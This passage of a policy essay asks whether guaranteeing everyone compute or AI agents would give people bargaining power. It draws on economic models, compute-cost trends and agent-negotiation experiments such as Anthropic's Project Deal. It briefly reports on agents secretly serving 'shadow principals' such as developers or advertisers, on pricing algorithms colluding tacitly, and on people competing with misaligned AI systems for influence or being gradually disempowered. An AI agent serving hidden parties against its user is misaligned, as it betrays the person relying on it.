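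However, much of the growth could come from small, cheap models. A government that promised each person a billion tokens could keep its promise for $70 a head by choosing a model of GPT-3.5's quality, which would be a poor negotiator.

### Three ways to fix the floor

A legislature could define the guarantee as a quantity of compute, a level of capability or a share of total compute. All three definitions could provide the same amount of compute in the first year, but they would be very different policies after five years.

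- **A fixed quantity** is a set amount of compute, such as a thousandth of an H100. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. Growth of 2.5 times a year for five years multiplies the total by 98, so each person would keep one ninety-eighth of her original share, and the public's 40% of the world's compute would become 0.4%. At the faster rate of 2025, when the total tripled, it would fall below 0.2%.
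- **A fixed capability** is an agent that can do specified things, such as handle a deposit dispute as well as a good 2026 model. Better software and hardware make this cheaper every year. If the price fell ninefold a year, $24 of service would cost less than a tenth of a cent after five years.
- **A fixed share** rises with the total. After five years of growth at 2.5 times a year, each person would have 98 times as much compute and the same fraction of the whole.

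Better models will make a fixed quantity of compute more useful, but its holder will still fall behind a company that buys more hardware every year. Guaranteeing a fixed level of capability costs a government the least, but it also gives people the least protection in a dispute. A tenant would be poorly protected against her landlord, for example, because his agent will improve and the guarantee doesn't require hers to keep up.

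A person keeps her relative position in hardware only if she receives a fixed share of all compute, and the cost of that share rises as the industry grows. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. Reserving 40% of the new capacity would therefore cost about $400 billion a year, or $50 for each person on Earth, not counting electricity or access to the best models.

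The size of an equal share also depends on the unit of measurement. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in one year while compute grew 2.6 times, because running agents depends heavily on the speed of memory and of the links between chips. A public share fixed in H100-equivalents could be filled with chips that have high rated compute but run agents slowly.

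### Are prices really falling?

The case for a fixed capability depends on falling prices, and the rate of decline varies more than Altman's figure of tenfold a year suggests. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level and the test. Over two years, the price would fall by a factor of 81 at the lowest rate and 810,000 at the highest, so a government that budgeted on the highest rate could badly underestimate the cost.

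Chips explain only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that computation per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, or fourfold in five years. The rest must come from better models, better ways of serving them and lower profit margins, which can't fall forever. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price of its tokens as gross profit, while Kimi K2.6 sells close to cost. Part of the price drop from switching to Kimi therefore comes from competition, though it can look like technical progress.

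The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows by a factor of 3.4 each year, while demand, roughly measured, grows by a factor of about 10. If these trends continue, it expects a shortage in which large models become more expensive and everyday users move to smaller ones.

These findings are compatible, since last year's capability can get much cheaper while buyers competing for chips drive up the price of the best capability available. The cheaper capability helps someone who wants a lease explained, but the rising price of the best models may matter more to someone in a dispute with a company that can afford them.

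### How far behind the guaranteed agent would be

A floor based on open-weight models would avoid the developer's price but give people models that lag the frontier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025.

Four months sounds short. One way to see what it amounts to is to use task length, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model completes half the time. Recent readings suggest that it doubles about every four months. The gap between two systems is then:

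gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If task length doubles every four months, the best system can manage tasks twice as long as a system four months behind can, and eight times as long as a system a year behind can. When the best system can manage tasks of 16 hours, the other two can manage 8 hours and 2 hours. If task length doubled every seven months instead, the factors would be about 1.5 and 3.3.

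Epoch AI's four-month figure also summarizes lags of different lengths. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Kimi K2.6 scored close to GPT-5 in May 2026, when GPT-5 was nine months old, and the lag on cyber tasks is six to seven months. Outsiders cannot test unreleased models, so the lag behind the best existing system may be longer.

The lag also depends on how much control a person wants. Few households could run a model with 500 gigabytes of weights, so a citizen who used Kimi K2.6 would rely on someone else's data centre. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Nobody else could switch off a model she ran on her own machine, but at the current pace of progress, the longest tasks it could do might be up to eight times shorter than those a frontier model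 could do.

An agent that can complete tasks eight times as long does not give its user eight times the power, because the advantage depends on the task. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that a model does well on METR's measure by succeeding more consistently at longer coding tasks. The measure does not cover other ways to gain an advantage in a dispute, such as hiring a lawyer or inventing a repair invoice. Suppose a deposit dispute would take a skilled person three hours. If both sides' agents can reliably do three hours of work, the landlord may gain little from an agent that can do twenty-four. If the tenant's agent can manage only two hours and the landlord's can manage sixteen, she may lose a case that a slightly better agent would have won.

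### What happens when people can sell

For anyone who sells her share, the scheme is a cash payment of about $18 a year at the wholesale price above, or more if she can sell finished tokens to the public.

Free resale would also undo much of the redistribution of compute. The supply of chips would be the same as before, and the same companies would want them most, so they would buy back most of what governments had handed out. Although some people would keep slices they could never have afforded to buy, the main lasting effect would be a transfer of money from the owners of chips to everyone else. That may be good policy, but a tax and a dividend would achieve it with less trouble.

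Holdings could then become more concentrated than they were at the start. In an illustration by Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together use 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the world as a whole, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If resale were allowed, they could also buy compute from the public's 40%.

A ban on selling compute to large companies would be hard to enforce, because a person could keep her allotment and take payment for running a company's jobs on it. Letting people sell only one month's compute at a time might work better. A tenant who sells a whole year's compute in January and gets into a dispute with her landlord in June has to buy some back at June's price, and in a shortage the money from January may not cover it. With the monthly limit, she would still have the next month's compute when the dispute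 began.

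## When a guaranteed agent gives bargaining power in theory

A tenant who still has compute when a dispute begins gains power only if the compute changes the terms she can get. Economists have a simple formula for how two parties split the benefits of a deal. Under this formula, a guaranteed agent could help its holder either by improving what she gets if the talks fail or by increasing her share of what the deal adds.

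### Splitting $100

Suppose a worker's job produces $100 of value a day, and she and her employer have to agree on how to divide it. In the model that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, the division depends on each side's outside option, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. Let S be the total, d1 the worker's outside option and d2 the employer's. An agreement then adds S − d1 − d2 to what the two would have had anyway. If the worker captures a fraction b of that gain (her bargaining weight), she ends up with:

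d1 + b(S − d1 − d2)

Nash treated the two sides alike, so b was one half. Later versions allow unequal weights. The formula above gives the division that maximises the product of the worker's gain raised to the power b and the employer's gain raised to the power 1 − b.

Suppose b = 0.3 and the employer earns nothing from the job without her, so d2 = 0. The table shows what she gets with and without an outside option of $20 (such as income from a small business her agent helps her run), and with and without a better negotiating agent that raises b to 0.5.

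| | Bargaining weight 0.3 | Bargaining weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No outside option | $30 | $50 |
| Outside option of $20 | $44 | $60 |

The $20 outside option adds only $14 at the lower weight, because it also shrinks the gain the two sides divide. Each extra dollar of outside option adds 1 − b dollars to her pay, so it helps poor negotiators most. The outside option is also harder to take away during the negotiation. Even if the employer's agent outclassed hers and b fell to zero, she would still get $20, because she could walk away with that much.

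The weight b reflects everything besides outside options that affects the split, not only skill. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the two sides take turns making offers, and b depends on how patient each side is. If a week's delay reduces a deal's value by 7% for the worker and 3% for the employer, b is 3 ÷ (3 + 7), or 0.3. A few months of savings would help the worker pay rent while she waits, which an agent that drafts her offers can't do. The savings might reduce her weekly loss to 3% and raise b to 0.5, the same value the better agent achieved.

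The $44 may also be too high. Nash's formula fits talks that might break down by accident, where even a poor outside option affects the deal. If talks end only when somebody chooses to leave, a worker with an offer of $30 has no reason to leave for $20, and both sides know it. Her outside option then doesn't improve her offer unless it exceeds $30.

### How the other side can cancel the gain

If the employer buys a better agent too, b may go back to 0.3. The worker's pay then falls from $50 to $30, or from $60 to $44 if she has the outside option. Experiments are needed to measure how far a gap in quality moves b. But a legislature that guarantees her an agent cannot guarantee her a value of b, because b depends on both agents.

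The employer can also improve its own outside option. If software could do enough of the job to earn the employer $40 a day without her, d2 would rise to 40. Even with b at 0.5, she would get half of the remaining $60, which is the $30 she started with.

Her position is weakest if the employer supplies the agent, perhaps as a perk of the job. If the employer can switch the agent off when talks fail, her small business closes, her outside option falls to zero, and she gets $50 instead of $60. If the employer can also switch it off during the talks, b drops to 0.3 and she is back at $30. If she has also come to rely on the agent so much that losing it costs her $10 a day, d1 is −10 and she gets $23, less than before she had the agent.

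The same reasoning applies to a citizen in a dispute with the government that issues her allotment, or a customer in a dispute with the AI company that runs her agent. Her bargaining power depends on what she still has after the dispute starts. The $50 and $60 also depend on the agent working for her alone. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may also serve "shadow principals" such as its developer, a platform or advertisers.

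### The power to say no

Advocates of basic income have long argued that an outside option makes people free. The political philosopher Karl Widerquist's version of this argument, in *Why we demand an unconditional basic income* (2011), defines freedom as the effective power to accept or refuse active cooperation with other willing people. People need food, water, shelter and somewhere to be. For most of human history they could hunt and gather without anyone's permission. Today governments, businesses and individuals own nearly all the resources, so a person without property has to meet some owner's conditions to live, and whoever controls her means of survival can make her do almost anything.

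Widerquist concludes that everyone should receive an unconditional income large enough to cover basic needs. He calls the freedom it protects a status, like not being a slave. A person either has enough to refuse or doesn't, and extra options above that line matter much less. He answers the complaint that recipients get something for nothing by arguing that they give up land and resources they could otherwise have used, because they respect other people's claims to them.

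Karl Widerquist illustrates the problem with a parable in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013). A casino opens in the Nevada desert. Its games are unfair, but nobody has to play, because there is open land for hundreds of miles around. Twenty years later, casinos own the whole state. Each owner tells a visitor that he is free to leave, which is true of that casino, but the visitor can only go to another one. Likewise, being able to choose among many employers or AI providers is no substitute for being able to do without all of them.

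In the formula, a basic income of $20 a day sets d1 at 20, and the employer cannot stop the payments. The income may also raise b by letting the worker wait. Neves and Merrill make a related point about domination. They argue that someone who urgently needs a job may have to give her employer sweeping power to interfere in her life, and that a basic income makes the need less urgent.

A government could give compute to everyone and require nothing in return, which would meet two of Widerquist's three conditions. Compute fails the third because it does not provide food or shelter. Selling it would not help much, since the equal share calculated earlier is worth only 5 to 80 cents a day.

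Widerquist accepts that direct access to resources, or benefits in kind, could in principle protect the power to refuse, though he thinks cash protects it best in a market economy. An advocate of universal basic compute might reply that an agent is a resource its holder can work with, as land was for her ancestors. But they could live off land without selling anything, whereas an agent earns her a living only if somebody buys what it produces. If everyone has a similar agent, the price of that work will probably fall.

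An agent can still make it easier to use exits that already exist. Widerquist's examples include a worker with an unacceptable job, a parent whose spouse controls the family's money, and a disabled person facing an intrusive welfare office. An agent might find the parent a refuge, a benefit and a lawyer in one evening, but someone else has to fund all three. So compute may strengthen a basic income or a welfare state without replacing either.

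A person with enough to live on can turn down a billionaire's offer as easily as a shopkeeper's, so an income floor still gives her the power to refuse when others get richer. But nobody can decline a lawsuit, a tax assessment or a new law, and in those cases the outcome depends partly on how well her side performs against the other.

### Absolute and positional uses

Some uses of an agent have an absolute value, one that depends only on how good that agent is. If it translates a tenancy agreement accurately or finds a benefit a family is entitled to, the family gains the same amount however good other people's agents are. Improvements to the agent also add less and less, because a translation with no mistakes can hardly get better. Sharp and colleagues expect that where such gains taper off, a good-enough tier may suffice for most everyday tasks.

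Other uses give a positional advantage. Suppose 100 people apply for ten flats and a government gives each of them an agent that writes excellent applications. There are still ten flats, so the average applicant's chance is still 10%. In an online auction that closes on a fixed second, the fastest agent gets the last bid, and making every agent ten times faster doesn't change which agent that is. Lobbyists compete for the attention of officials who can read only so much. In all three cases, a person whose agent stays the same does worse when her rivals' agents improve. A fixed minimum is therefore enough only for absolute uses.

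Guarantees can even make a positional contest worse for everyone. A commenter on Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* observed that some effort is useful because it signals what people really want or can do. AI has made it trivial to send tailored CVs, which makes it harder to match people with jobs. The commenter thought AI interviewers might help but was unsure whether the net effect would be good.

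Many tasks are partly absolute and partly positional. Finding a benefit is absolute if everyone eligible gets paid, and positional if the fund runs out first. Sharp and colleagues warn that public services may come to be designed around agents, in which case a citizen would need one just to get what she gets today. Litigation is also partly absolute. A tenant who never answers a claim usually loses by default, so an agent that files a defence on time helps her a lot even if the landlord's agent is much better. Once the defence is filed, the gap between the agents starts to matter, though a dated photograph of an undamaged wall is strong evidence whoever presents it.

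### One person against 10,000 agents

A formula that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced gives a rough idea of the odds in a positional contest. If one side puts in effort x and the other y, the first side's chance of winning is:

x^r ÷ (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r describes how strongly effort affects the outcome. When r = 1, each side's chance equals its share of the total effort.

One unit is the effort of one guaranteed agent. Suppose a person with one unit faces an actor with 10,000 agents, each eight times as effective, for a total of 80,000 units. The factor of eight is the gap in task length that corresponds to a one-year lag, and task length is only a rough guide to effectiveness. The table shows the person's chance alone and in pools of different sizes, drawn from a population of a million with the same interest.

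| People who pool | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 284 | 1 in 80,001 | 1 in 6.4 billion |
| 10,000 (1%) | 26% | 11% | 1.5% |
| 80,000 (8%) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 (all) | 78% | 93% | 99.4% |

When r = 1, a person acting alone has almost no chance of winning, 1% of the population acting together wins about 11% of the time, and the whole population acting together wins about 93% of the time. Weak parties do better when luck plays a large part (r = 0.5). When effort is decisive (r = 2), a small group has very little chance of winning.

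The lone person's odds are probably better than 1 in 80,001, because an actor with 10,000 agents rarely has only one opponent. If 5,000 tenants bring disputes at the same time and their landlord spreads his agents evenly, each tenant faces two agents, or 16 units, and wins about 1 time in 17. With a million separate disputes at once, each person would have the same 93% chance of winning as a single pool. People could therefore get some of the benefit of organising by bringing their disputes at the same time, although a landlord who reuses one standard defence needs fewer agents per case.

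The actor also chooses how hard to fight. Suppose a planning decision is worth the price of 400,000 units to it, and r = 1. Against one person, it does best by using about 630 units. Against 10,000 people, it does best with about 53,000, which leaves them a 16% chance of winning. Against 100,000 people, it uses 100,000 and each side has an even chance. Against 400,000 people, it does best not to fight. A small pool can therefore provoke more opposition than it overcomes, using up resources on both sides, while a large pool may deter the actor from contesting the decision at all.

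A pool also weakens if its agents fall further behind the actor's. Suppose a government fixes the capability of the guaranteed agent while the actor's agents improve eightfold a year. The million people who began with a 93% chance would have a 61% chance after one year and a 16% chance after two.

All these figures assume that having more agents can make up for their lower quality. That depends largely on how varied the agents are, and a million copies of one government-issued model would vary little. If a group's useful work grew only with the square root of its size, the million would count as 1,000 and the actor's 10,000 better agents as 800, so the pool's chance would fall from 93% to 56%. Extra agents don't help at all on some tasks, such as finding a flaw in a contract that only the better model can spot.

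### Whether agents make pooling cheap

In the model, people have a strong reason to pool, but organising takes effort, which Krier thinks agents could nearly eliminate. In his example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name a collective price for accepting the increase. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, also predicts that agents will dramatically reduce this kind of effort, with results that depend partly on whether agents can operate across platforms. Residents whose agents cannot reach one another would find it hard to form a coalition.

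A coalition gains bargaining power mainly by worsening the other side's outside option, which is what that side gets if there is no deal. If the factory can go ahead without one resident, it loses nothing when she refuses, so her agreement creates no gain for her to share. If all 10,000 residents can block the project and refuse together, the factory loses the whole project.

Even when coordination is easy, people are still tempted to let others do the work. In the pool of a million, one more person raises the chance of winning by about 1 in 15 million. If winning is worth $1,000 to her, her contribution is worth less than a hundredth of a cent to her, and she would do better to use her compute for something else. Coalitions can overcome this by paying only their members, which is possible with compensation for pollution but not with a change in the law that benefits everyone.

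Some members may also hold out for more. Krier proposes a bargaining club for homeowners who face a developer. Each homeowner privately states the lowest price she would accept, and software turns the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same price. The common price is meant to remove any gain from exaggerating, but it may not do so for the homeowner whose figure sets it. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, the highest figure sets the price, and the developer will pay up to $100,000 in total. If the third homeowner claims $33,000, the developer still accepts, paying $99,000 in total, and she gains $3,000.

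Krier would deter exaggerated claims with a tax on the value each owner states. An owner who said her home was worth $10 million in order to block a project would owe tax on $10 million. But the tax would also fall on people who sincerely do not want to sell, and a poor owner might not be able to afford to keep refusing.

Poverty also weakens a coalition. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now. Ten thousand farmers in the same position might also accept a low price when they bargain together, and accept it faster. Krier would address inequality by giving everyone a basic allocation of compute, with targeted support for democratic and legal uses, but more compute does not make a person less desperate for money.

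The stronger side can coordinate as well. Sharp and colleagues note that pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high without explicit agreement. A landlord could also offer a few influential tenants a private settlement before the rest organise.

Krier relies on courts to enforce agents' agreements, which leaves open how an agent would help someone whose opponent is the state. He considers the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that a ruler cannot credibly promise not to abuse power later, because nobody can enforce the promise against the ruler. Krier replies that automated audits and public records of agents' deals would give rulers more to lose by abusing power. They might, but a government that ignores its own courts may also ignore an audit.

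### Copying the stronger side's strategy

A more hopeful argument for a share of compute comes from AI safety research. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano considered whether people could keep their influence over the long-run future in competition with AI systems that do not share their goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system uses to gain influence, people with similar resources can use an equivalent one. If so, people who start with 99% of the world's resources can expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

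The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

To apply the argument to a floor, suppose the public holds 40% of the world's compute and its largest rival holds 10%. The public could form four coalitions, each as large as the rival, and each could copy whatever the rival does. By symmetry, no coalition should end up with less influence than the rival, so the public should have four times the rival's influence. On this view, no individual has to match the biggest company as long as the public's combined share is large.

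The public has less influence if its agents lag behind the frontier. Under Tullock's formula with r = 1, a public with 40% of the compute has 40% of the influence when its agents are as good as everyone else's. If everyone else's systems are twice as effective, which is equivalent to a four-month lag, the public's influence falls to 25%. If they are eight times as effective, it falls to about 8%.

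A lag also makes the rival's strategy harder to copy. The public's agents may not understand it or may be unable to carry it out. Even if they can do so a year later, the rival may already have the patents, the customers and the best sites for data centres. And if better systems earn higher returns, the rival can reinvest those returns and increase its share every year, so the public's share would fall below 40%.

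Even with equal technology, two other conditions would have to hold. First, the public would have to invest its compute as single-mindedly as its rivals do, but people will want to use much of theirs for translation, homework and entertainment. Second, the agents would have to be loyal and good at gaining influence that their users can direct later. An agent that only follows instructions will also carry out its user's mistakes, which a rival's agent can exploit.

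Christiano's assumption is most useful for testing the proposals. A fixed share of compute, run on frontier models by well-organised coalitions, comes close to meeting its conditions, while a fixed number of tokens from an older model does not.

### Leverage that comes from being needed

People have usually had leverage because others needed them. In the formula, this need is S − d2, the amount the employer loses if the worker leaves. Suppose the employer can use AI to earn $90 of the $100 without her. If she has no outside option, an agent with a bargaining weight of 0.3 gets her $3 a day, and a perfect agent, which captures the whole gain, gets her $10. If AI can earn the employer the full $100 without her (d2 = 100), even the perfect agent gets her nothing.

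Drago and Laine extend this argument to whole societies in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect companies to stop hiring at entry level first and then lay off people higher up. People starting their careers would therefore lose their leverage first, when they have had the least time to save or buy shares. As capital comes to matter more than labour, Drago and Laine fear that today's distribution of power may become permanent, leaving people without power no way to gain it.

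Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over institutions without any sudden breakthrough in AI. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, people would lose explicit means of control, and institutions would lose what the paper calls implicit alignment. An army that needs soldiers and a tax office that needs clerks have to consider what those people will put up with. If AI does their work, that restraint disappears even if no law changes, and giving each former clerk an excellent agent would not restore it.

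*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. People could react while they still have leverage, for example by striking, voting for limits or demanding shares in AI companies. The criticism doesn't show that they will, but it makes the timing of a guarantee important, because people can bargain for lasting rights while they are still needed and may not be able to later.

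Ownership is one such right. A shareholder receives dividends whether or not anyone needs her work, so shares improve her outside option, as a basic income does. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, the owners of chips and robots receive nearly all income once AI can do every essential task. But property depends on a state that protects it, and in Drago and Laine's argument the state no longer has a reason to care about ordinary people. A small shareholder is safest if she holds the same class of shares as large investors, because it is then harder to take away her rights without threatening theirs.

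Votes also give people power that doesn't depend on what they can produce. A majority can tax AI companies even if no company needs its labour. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) doubts that equal votes will remain equal in practice. The paper argues that one person, one vote assumes citizens bring roughly similar mental capacity to collective decisions, and that this capacity now depends on which model a citizen can run. Access to frontier models would then limit who can participate effectively.

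Many democrats would answer that votes are equal because people have equal standing, whatever their abilities, and large differences in education have never changed that. Lovén's worry is stronger as a claim about influence between elections, when organised groups compete to shape what officials hear. He adds that a partial remedy may only change who controls access. Power stays with chip owners if governments provide open-weight models without public compute, and moves to whoever runs the public scheme if they provide public compute without open models. He thinks the two could work if the rules tie them together.

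People can regain leverage by bargaining together if they still have something that AI companies want. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that journalists, researchers and creative professionals should bargain collectively with the companies that build AI products from their work. One journalist who withholds her articles makes no difference to a model, but a whole profession withholding its work might. This leverage lasts only as long as the companies need new human work. People whose labour nobody needs gain nothing by withholding it together, whatever agents they have.

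The public could gain bargaining power by withholding compute. AI companies need chips, so a public that held 40% of the world's supply could bargain over the terms on which it sold access, as long as its members had not already sold their shares individually. If the public were guaranteed a fixed share of the supply, it would keep this leverage until the companies could easily build enough capacity of their own. If it were guaranteed a fixed quantity instead, it would lose the leverage within a few years as the world's supply grew.

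## Experiments in which stronger and weaker agents negotiate

Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure how far a better agent shifts the split of a deal, which the bargaining formula does not specify. They have AI agents of different quality trade with each other. Most of these experiments use imaginary goods, but Anthropic ran one with real goods.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to come across. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for a personal agent and gave each person a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without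 consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people later met to hand over the goods. Participants did not know which market was real, or that some agents were weaker, until they had answered a survey.

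Agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and each person's agent took part in 5.4 deals on average. In the two mixed markets, Opus users closed an average of 2.07 more deals than Haiku users, after adjusting for differences between people.

Opus also got better prices. Across all four markets, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Relative to the mean price of $20.05, the weaker agent cost its user about 13% on a sale and 12% on a purchase. The mean is a fairer comparison than the median of $12 because a few expensive items can drive the average differences.

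All three differences would be unlikely if the two models were equally good. The probability of a difference at least this large (the p-value) would then be 0.001 for the number of deals, 0.030 for selling prices and 0.015 for buying prices. The price estimates are less reliable than the estimate for the number of deals, because Anthropic assigned models at random but could not assign deals at random. If Opus agents were also better at finding promising trades, the price estimates may overstate how much better they haggled. An item offered by Opus was about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

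Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also started by asking for about $26 more. After Anthropic accounted for that, the remaining effect of about $1 was not significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid.

The participants were coworkers who volunteered, spent their employer's money and traded cheap goods in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive. A landlord's agent would have more reason to press its advantage. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its best model is worth having, though it published its data and full statistical results.

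### Whether the losers noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Opus users were 0.2 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant.

Anthropic also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. A split this uneven could easily arise by chance (p = 0.345).

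Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the disadvantage itself. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. The fairness scale has a similar weakness, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions can average out to 4. People may also have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars. In the real market, where every agent ran on Opus, one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

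Participants saw the results of all four markets before they ranked them, but a customer in an ordinary market sees only her own deal. She has even less chance of noticing that a better agent would have saved her $2.45. If governments supplied agents, they could not rely on complaints to reveal such losses. They would have to compare the prices that different people's agents obtained for similar things.

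### What Project Deal leaves out

Everyone in Project Deal negotiated through an agent, so the experiment shows how a weaker agent compares with a stronger one, but not how it compares with negotiating in person. Suppose the owner of the folding bike would have got $30 by haggling himself. Haiku's price of $38 would then have gained him $8, and Opus's price of $65 would have gained him $35. If he would have got $50 himself, using Haiku cost him $12.

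Anthropic also did not run a market in which everyone had Haiku. Haiku users might be at no disadvantage in such a market, since nobody would have a better agent to use against them. Or they might close fewer deals because Haiku is worse at finding trades that suit both sides. A guarantee of modest agents for everyone would be more attractive in the first case, at least until some people bought better ones.

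### When both sides upgrade

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models in simulations where a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low, and each extra round of talks makes the deal worth less. In one part of the study, they compared every pairing of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, including the one in which both sides had the weaker model. The table shows the buyer's share of the gains.

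| | Seller has GPT-5-mini | Seller has GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer has GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Buyer has GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

If a deal creates $100 of value and both sides use GPT-5-mini, the buyer gains $41.90. The buyer's gain falls to $35.20 if only the seller upgrades to GPT-5.2, then rises to $37.90 if the buyer upgrades too. The buyer recovers only $2.70 of the $6.70 lost because two copies of GPT-5.2 settle on terms that favour the seller more than two copies of GPT-5-mini do.

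The same upgrade is worth $10.40 to the buyer if the seller still has GPT-5-mini. On these figures, guaranteeing buyers a better model would help them most against sellers who had not bought one, and large companies are unlikely to be among those sellers.

Patience mattered more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told the agents how quickly delay would reduce the deal's value for each side. In these pairings, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the buyer was the impatient side to about 67% when the seller was. The difference between the best and worst pairing of models was 17 points. This fits the theory that savings strengthen a worker by letting her wait. A person could instruct her agent to act more patiently than she is. This sometimes helped in the experiment, but the other side's agent took the stated patience as fact, and a real employer might not believe it.

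With all nine models that Liang and Xu tested, outcomes were closer to an even split than theory predicted, which is encouraging for people in a weak position. When the seller was much more patient, buyers' agents got 40% of the gains on average, instead of the predicted 13%. When the buyer was much more patient, buyers' agents got 71% instead of the predicted 91%. If ordinary commercial agents kept this tendency, delegation could reduce the disadvantage of being desperate for a deal. But a company could instruct or train its own agent to hold out for more.

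Capability predicted who would win negotiations within OpenAI's family of models, but not between the best models of different companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the gains and ended with 67% on average as a buyer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max ranked in the same top tier but kept only 27% as a seller. If a government bought one company's model for every citizen, their agents would all have the same bargaining habits, which could be poor even if the model scored well on other tests.

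These habits are also hard to detect by testing a model against itself. Gemini 3 Pro split the gains roughly evenly when it played both sides. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that represent individual users, tries to avoid this problem by scripting the other side's economic decisions. According to the paper, when a language model plays the opponent freely, the result depends on which model it is.

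### Why weak sellers lose more than weak buyers

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over 100 real consumer products, from electronics to cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and each buyer's agent had a budget. Nine models played both roles against each other. All of them date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the figures are best read as describing past models.

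Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured how inequality between agents affects prices, treating DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three older or smaller models as weak ones. They used two copies of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with each other as the baseline, and compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Compared with the baseline, weak buyers facing a strong seller paid about 1% to 2% more, and weak sellers facing a strong buyer received 7% to 14% less.

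The buyers' loss is larger than it looks because it is a percentage of the whole price, most of which was never in dispute. A buyer with GPT-3.5 got an average discount of 3.0%, compared with 6.1% for one with DeepSeek-R1, so the weaker agent got about half the discount. Expensive houses also pushed the average price above $1.4 million, and 2% of that is nearly $30,000. The sellers' loss is also understated, because it is measured as a fall in price. The goods cost the seller the same, so profit fell by a larger percentage.

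The next table covers the three experiments. They use different units, so the table is useful mainly for comparing sellers with buyers in the same row.

| Experiment | Weaker and stronger agent | Cost to a seller with the weaker agent | Cost to a buyer with the weaker agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 | $2.68 an item | $2.45 an item |
| Zhu, Sun and colleagues | Three older or smaller models, DeepSeek-R1 | 7% to 14% of the price | 1% to 2% of the price |
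| Liang and Xu | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 | 14 points of the gains | 3 points of the gains |

In two of the three experiments, sellers with the weaker agent lost much more than buyers with the weaker agent. A published retail price may explain part of this in the consumer experiment, because it gives even a weak buying agent a reason to refuse a higher price. Sellers had no such protection, and weak selling agents conceded too much under pressure. In Project Deal, where the second-hand goods had no retail price, buyers and sellers lost about the same amount.

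The difference between buyers and sellers could matter for wages, since workers sell their labour. None of these experiments tested wage negotiations, but if the pattern held there, people with weak agents would lose more as workers than as shoppers. Published pay scales might help them the way retail prices seem to help buyers.

### Ruinous deals disappear before the gap does

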